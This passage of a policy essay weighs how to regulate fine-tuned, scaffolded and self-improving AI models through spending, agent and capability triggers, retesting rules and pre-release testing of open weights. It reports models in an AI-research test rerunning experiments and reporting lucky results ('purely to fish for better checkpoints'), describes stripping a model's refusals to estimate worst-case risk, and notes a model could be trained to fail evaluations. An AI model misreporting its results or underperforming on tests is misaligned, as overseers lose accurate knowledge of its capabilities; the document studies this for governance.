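| System | Builders test and safeguard systems that are much more capable than their base models | Only if the group releases its agent or a regulator finds it |
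| Entity | Companies adopt risk policies and safety committees, and perhaps need a license | Very little |
| Agent | Agents carry IDs and have limits on what they can access | Only when the agent uses outside services that enforce this |
| Cloud | Providers check customers and look for signs of misuse | None, unless the group rents chips or uses a hosted model |

The paper concedes that entity governance is weak for open-weight models, and the same problem affects much of its other advice. For instance, it suggests that developers watch public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new scaffolds and then reassess their models. The developer of a closed model could then tighten its safeguards, but the publisher of an open-weight model could only warn people.

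The paper's fallback is to make society more resilient. For example, companies that make custom DNA could screen their orders, which could stop a dangerous one no matter which model helped design it. A big advantage of such defenses is that nobody needs to find the group first, but each works against only some kinds of harm.

### Regulating the company

The case for changing the target of regulation is much stronger for large developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies according to what they spend. Its sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. At its spending rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would pass that threshold within six weeks on computing for research and development alone.

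Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than like drugs, because the risk depends on how a company tests, guards, combines and uses its models. A drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a sound product risky, so American law often regulates the bank itself.

The sample text counts only activity intended to "develop or train" advanced models, so money spent purely on scaffolds might not count toward the $1 billion. This matters little once other spending has brought a company under the law, because the company's duties can then cover fine-tuning, scaffolds, heavy inference and any technique invented later.

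The advantage is clearest when AI does the research. Suppose a model above a compute threshold discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses the design to train a successor that stays below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide under a compute rule whether the successor inherits the first model's status, whether the answer changes if people did half the work, and what happens when the successor designs another model. These questions don't affect whether a spending rule applies.

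Companies also wouldn't need to work out when a modified model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered developers report, at regular intervals, major new capabilities they have found. Between reports, they would disclose any major decision likely to produce a substantial gain in capability, whether it involved new weights or a new scaffold.

A company might try to avoid the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. That seems right for companies of this size. The trigger would also cover a start-up with huge investment and no revenue, which is exempt from SB 53's heavier duties under that law's revenue test.

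The spending trigger exempts small developers by design. Ball and Ramakrishnan see this as an advantage because it protects start-ups and lets regulators concentrate on a few companies. The exemption also leaves a large gap, because self-improvement can cost far less than the trigger. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search cost $22,000, about 1/45,000 of the trigger. DeepSeek's published costs for V3 and R1 total $5.9 million, or 0.6 percent of the trigger, although the company's full research budget was larger.

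In response to this objection, they acknowledge that rules for large companies would still be necessary but might not be adequate if models well behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons. They considered separate rules for the next tier of companies, but doubt that dangerous development would stay within a manageable number of them for long. They also warn that strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They admit that, beyond heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everything behind the frontier.

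### Arguments over rules for agents

Rules for agent systems could in principle fill that gap, but they might also cover much ordinary software. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill on AI in important decisions such as hiring. Because a social media site's algorithm influences who sees a job advertisement, an employer that advertised a job there might have had to write an assessment of the algorithm's effects.

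Supporters of system rules respond by proposing narrower triggers, but the obvious ones are poorly suited to self-improvement. A trigger based on use, like the EU's list of sensitive areas, leaves out an agent whose only job is to improve its own code, and one based on scale of deployment leaves out an agent with a single user. Autonomy is a better trigger, and the European Commission can already consider a model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. But ordinary coding agents also work for long periods without supervision, so a trigger based on autonomy alone would cover them too.

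Goemans and colleagues would concentrate on systems that are significantly more capable than their base models, especially in coding, AI research and cybersecurity. This is the most promising of the narrower triggers, but which systems it covers depends on the baseline. The Darwin Gödel Machine's large gain, for example, was over a bare scaffold. Most good commercial coding agents would probably qualify if the legal baseline were a bare model, but hardly any would if it were the best public scaffold.

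Another difficulty is that a scaffold's effect depends on the model inside it. *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) reports that a full set of written procedures made a 35-billion-parameter model perform worse, while a single sentence telling it to verify what it had written helped. A frontier model could make good use of the full set. The paper suggests, but doesn't claim to have proved, that the smaller model had no capacity to spare for following the procedures while doing the task.

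A regulator therefore can't label a scaffold dangerous or safe without considering the model it runs on. This is a good reason to test the whole system, as Goemans and colleagues want, but it means many more tests. Ten scaffolds and ten models make a hundred systems, and someone who downloads a scaffold can connect it to a model that its author never tried.

Scaffolds also change too often for a rule that requires approval of each version. Periodic reports would solve this for a large company, which has staff to write them and is easy for a regulator to find. They make less sense for an agent like Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its tools during a task. Even if a regulator approved one version, it would need a way to confirm that this version was the one running, and Ansari identifies verification as the main bottleneck in every scenario for governing inference.

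Goemans and colleagues want rules for agent systems and companies to add to the rules for models, which they expect to remain important. One could object that the base model still limits what any scaffold or amount of inference can achieve. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best-known systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They answer that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the most capable systems still depend on the best models.

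That answer is convincing, but it also makes the publisher of an open-weight model more important. Before publication, a regulator can ask one known organization to test the model with good scaffolds and plenty of inference compute. Afterward, it would have to find everyone who had improved a copy.

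## Capability tests as a trigger for modified models

DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics with about a third of the compute in the European threshold, and the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score with no training compute at all. A rule based on test results could cover both. Under a capability trigger, duties apply once tests show that a model or system can do certain things, whatever compute went into it. Such a rule needs four parts:

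- a named ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon
- a test that measures it
- a pass mark
- a rule for when to test again

For modified models, the retesting rule matters most. A model can score below the pass mark at release and above it a year later because someone fine-tuned it or built a better scaffold.

### Thresholds in company policies

The most detailed capability triggers are in the safety policies of AI companies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The April 2025 version sets two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with how OpenAI researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation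 of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. Older versions expressed it in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra operations. For example, a model trained with 10^25 operations by a method twice as efficient as the standard one has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. The threshold was two years of that growth in one year, or 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to a thousandfold.

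The policy applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A trigger that includes expectations gives an earlier warning than a test can, but it depends on the company judging its own future honestly.

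A few days earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (the interval was roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. If a law set the threshold at twice the earlier pace, this measurement couldn't show whether Anthropic had reached it. Outsiders can't make a much better estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

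Both companies define their self-improvement thresholds in terms of a large research organization's output. Someone running a self-improving agent on eight rented chips has no research team for the model to assist and no earlier rate of progress to compare with. A trigger for modified open-weight models would have to be based on a more specific ability, such as finding security flaws or designing a training method.

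### When to test again

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months regardless. The 2024 version kept the fourfold rule but changed the time limit to six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

The fourfold rule would rarely have prompted a test of a model modified with little compute. s1's fine-tuning used 1/770,000 as much compute as training Qwen2.5-32B. In principle, effective compute should count a better method as additional compute, but measuring how much better the method is already requires a test. The time limit avoided this problem because, once it expired, testers would try the latest scaffolds and training methods even on a model whose weights hadn't changed.

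In February 2026, Anthropic replaced both rules with risk reports every three to six months, plus an extra assessment when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report. It also began tracking general progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that it combines many benchmarks into one score and works even if a model has taken only some of them. The basic formula is:

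- expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

An index like this makes it easy to compare a modified model with its parent. It is less useful for finding a dangerous improvement in one field, because it combines all fields into a single number. R1's gain over V3 was very large on the AIME but slight on MMLU, and a regulator looking only at the index could miss a gain that was similarly concentrated in biology.

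### Capability rules in European law

The EU AI Act already lets the European Commission designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, it can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The Act's criteria include benchmark results and the model's size, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. R1 would have been a reasonable candidate in January 2025.

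The heavier duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, so nobody has to guess whether a designation is coming. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons. This process is fair to developers, but designation probably comes too late for an open-weight model, because people will have downloaded the weights before the Commission decides.

Designation also has two weaknesses when an outsider modifies a model. The standard for "most advanced" rises over time, so a derivative could be good enough at biology to be dangerous but too far behind the leaders to qualify. And the duties fall on the provider, but a modifier below the one-third threshold normally doesn't count as one.

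The Act allows the Commission to go further and adopt benchmarks that create a presumption of systemic risk, as the threshold of 10^25 operations does now. When the Commission issued the guidelines, the presumption had only two triggers, both based on compute. These were the 10^25 threshold and the one-third rule for modifying a model already classified as having systemic risk.

The voluntary code of practice for systemic-risk models deals more directly with derivative models. A company can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already fully assessed. For instance, it can skip hiring outside evaluators. The company must not foresee any materially different risks, and the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick, relevant benchmarks, beyond a negligible margin of error. The company must also know of no difference, such as weaker safeguards,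 that would be likely to increase the risk.

This rule depends on results, not on how much compute the change used. If a $14 fine-tuning run greatly improved a model's hacking scores, the company could no longer rely on the old assessment. The code also lists all three routes to a better model (further training, new tools and extra inference compute) among the changes that can require an updated report. For a company's most capable models, it requires updates at least every six months. But the code binds only companies that sign it, and the shortcut of relying on an old assessment requires detailed knowledge of the earlier model, which someone who downloaded the weights may not have.

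### How precise the tests are

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, given here at a 50 percent success rate rather than AISI's 80 percent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check.

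The exact time horizons are uncertain. In January, METR (2026) disclosed that it had timed humans on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that plausible systematic errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but would barely change the doubling time.

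If that error, a factor of 2.3, applied to the 27-hour figure, the true horizon could be 12 hours or 62, which would make a pass mark of 24 hours hard to apply. At the current pace, though, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress, so models would reach the pass mark about four months too early or too late.

This imprecision is also mostly a problem for the strongest models, for which the available tasks are too easy. A modified 32-billion-parameter model would usually complete much shorter tasks, and METR has more tasks of that length and more human completion times for comparison. METR's warning that capabilities are getting harder to measure therefore applies less to most open-weight derivatives than to frontier models.

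Tests of judgment remain difficult at any level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Real work can also be messier than benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google reported about AI use inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

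### Testing whether a model can improve models

A trigger for self-improvement would ideally test whether a model can invent a better way to train models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind that Epoch AI built. The benchmark was a recent human invention that the models had never seen, a method for an AI to teach itself from its past mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 chip-hours to find a method as good.

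On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and at equal training time the part that followed the rules achieved 15 percent. Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, according to Owen's full report. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs and reported lucky results. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A regulator who relied on the models' own reports of their research would have overestimated both.

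The test began to go out of date before Epoch AI published it. Newer models' training data probably described the human method, so the models no longer had to invent it, though they still failed to match it. A version of the test used in law would need a steady supply of unpublished inventions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* avoided the problem by using two unpublished papers and having the original researchers grade the agents' answers. The agents did all the engineering but made little progress on the research questions. The design is good, but it takes experts' time and can't easily be run thousands of times a year.

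A model that fails these tests may still be capable of the kinds of self-improvement that already work. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its scaffold without a new training method, and SEAL only needed to write good study notes. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than 60 AI research tasks and rates how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Regulators could use a list like this to set separate pass marks for editing code, generating data and choosing experiments. But the ratings are subjective, and deciding which combination of tasks is dangerous to automate would require an untested theory.

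Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead measures how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company uses its compute. California would need a measure like this to use its proposed power to cap self-improvement. This approach works for a company that lets evaluators in, but not for someone modifying Qwen at home.

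### Perplexity as a simpler measure

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, the measure in scaling laws:

- perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely ones. Pachocki suggested limits based partly on this measure. Companies would agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

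Perplexity has an advantage over compute for open-weight models because anyone with the base model's weights can measure it by running the model on fresh text, without the developer's training records. Perplexity also reflects more efficient training, which a count of operations does not capture.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead researcher on the 2020 scaling-laws paper, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarizes them, loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing the training mix or the test format, and a cap would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

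The report gives these figures, with capability on Anthropic's version of the index:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, and therefore the best pre-training, but o3 is 12 points more capable. o1 is 15.5 points ahead of GPT-4o at the same loss. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rises 16.6 points a year on its own index. If the two scales are similar, post-training added nearly a year of progress.

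A perplexity limit could still slow progress. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models and estimated that they would have improved by 6.9 points a year if the perplexity of their base models had stayed the same, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. On that evidence, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models.

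Halving the speed might be worthwhile for pacing large companies, but it doesn't help identify a modified model. V3 and R1 share a base model, and all scaffolds built around Qwen2.5-32B share another. Measuring the modified model's perplexity wouldn't solve this, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and fine-tuning can make a model worse at that while making it better at a dangerous task. As an extreme example of how to cheat, Ivanov describes a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable.

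### Testing open weights before release

Before releasing a model, a publisher can modify it in the ways other people are likely to and test the result. OpenAI accepts this principle for open weights in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI applied it before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the model that later won gold in the programming olympiad.

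The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then used reinforcement learning to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

Testing only the released version would have been badly misleading. On one biology test it scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version did better than the human experts. On all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified version still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High". The two scored about the same on outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. In cybersecurity the extra training made little difference, and every model failed the simulated network attacks unless it received hints.

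OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the modified model did not reach "High" in either field. Wallace and colleagues also judged that it added little to what people could already do with other open-weight models. But they warned that a series of releases, each of which looks harmless by this standard, could together bring open models up to a dangerous level.

This is much better evidence than most publishers provide, and it covers a kind of modifier that compute rules would probably miss. At $2 an hour, an attacker with a million dollars could rent enough H100 time for at most 1.8 × 10^24 operations, or 37 percent of what it took to train gpt-oss-120b. At a more realistic third of the chips' rated speed, the share is about 12 percent, well below the EU's one-third threshold.

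### Why a 2025 result expires

Wallace and colleagues could only try the methods available in 2025, and they found that drawing more answers and choosing among them helped very little. Within months, Samadi and colleagues' tournament method raised the olympiad score of the same model, gpt-oss-120b, by almost half compared with picking answers at random. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* then used the model to set several records, including one in chip programming, for a few hundred dollars each. Neither result shows that the model became dangerous, and both relied on programs or tests to score the answers. But OpenAI's imaginary attacker had thousands of times more money than some of these later results required, so a larger budget would not have made up for the missing techniques.

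Other gaps between the study's methods and the best available ones may have grown since. The study used simple scaffolds, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that better ones could raise the scores. They also trained the model on successful attempts by a forerunner of o3, which had little effect, but someone today could use a far stronger model as the teacher.

For self-improvement, OpenAI tested only the default model and didn't try to raise its scores through fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the model wasn't close to "High" in that category, and that a little more training was unlikely to improve the necessary skills much. This was probably right for automating research at OpenAI, but it applies less to narrower loops, such as the one that set a record in chip programming.

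A sensible rule would require the publisher to repeat the tests, perhaps every six months, for as long as people use the model. If each round cost $1 million, testing would cost $2 million a year per model, which OpenAI could afford but a university couldn't. If a later test went badly, the publisher could only warn people and withhold the next model.

### Who tests the thousandth derivative

Some modifications will go beyond anything the publisher tried, but testing every modified model would be expensive. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 fine-tuning links on Hugging Face. Epoch AI's test used 3,000 chip-hours per model, or $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so giving it to every fine-tuned model would cost more than $1.1 billion. OpenRSI, a project building harder tests of how well AI can develop AI, lists sample tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 chip-hours per run. New tests are also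 expensive to create. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and easily cost a million dollars.

A host such as Hugging Face could instead run a cheap test on every upload and reserve the expensive one for models that improved on their parent. A 198-question test, the size of GPQA Diamond, costs a dollar or less to run on a 32-billion-parameter model. But the scores are noisy. If a model's true score is 50 percent, its standard error on 198 questions is:

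- √(0.5 × 0.5 / 198) = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points

If the host flagged every model that scored more than two standard errors, or 7.1 points, above its parent's true score, it would flag about 2.3 percent of the models that hadn't improved, purely by chance. Among 191,072 models, that makes about 4,400 false alarms, and giving each of these models the $6,000 test would cost $26 million. The rule would only just have caught s1, whose score on GPQA Diamond rose by 7.6 points. A longer test would reduce the errors, and $26 million is a realistic budget for a government or a group of large companies, so cost alone doesn't make this impossible.

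Incomplete elicitation is harder to fix because the host sees the weights but not the scaffold that someone will put around them. Changing only the scaffold tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than its absolute limit. This bounds the amount of testing, though the answer still changes whenever someone publishes a better method. An uploader who wanted to avoid attention could also train the model to fail the test, for example by refusing, which is how gpt-oss-120b scored zero.

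A capability trigger also gives people less notice than a compute threshold, because nobody can be sure of a model's test score until the model exists. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one model on 1,000 chosen examples and another on 1,000 random ones. A pass mark of 45 percent on the 2024 AIME would have covered the first model but not the second, and nobody could have confirmed that before training them.

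For small developers, the fairest solution is probably to apply the duty only when they publish a model. They could train freely, run a standard test afterward, and publish only if the model scored below the threshold or they accepted the extra duties. This fits s1 well, since a short test adds little to a 26-minute training run. The rule would not cover an agent that someone keeps improving in private and never publishes.
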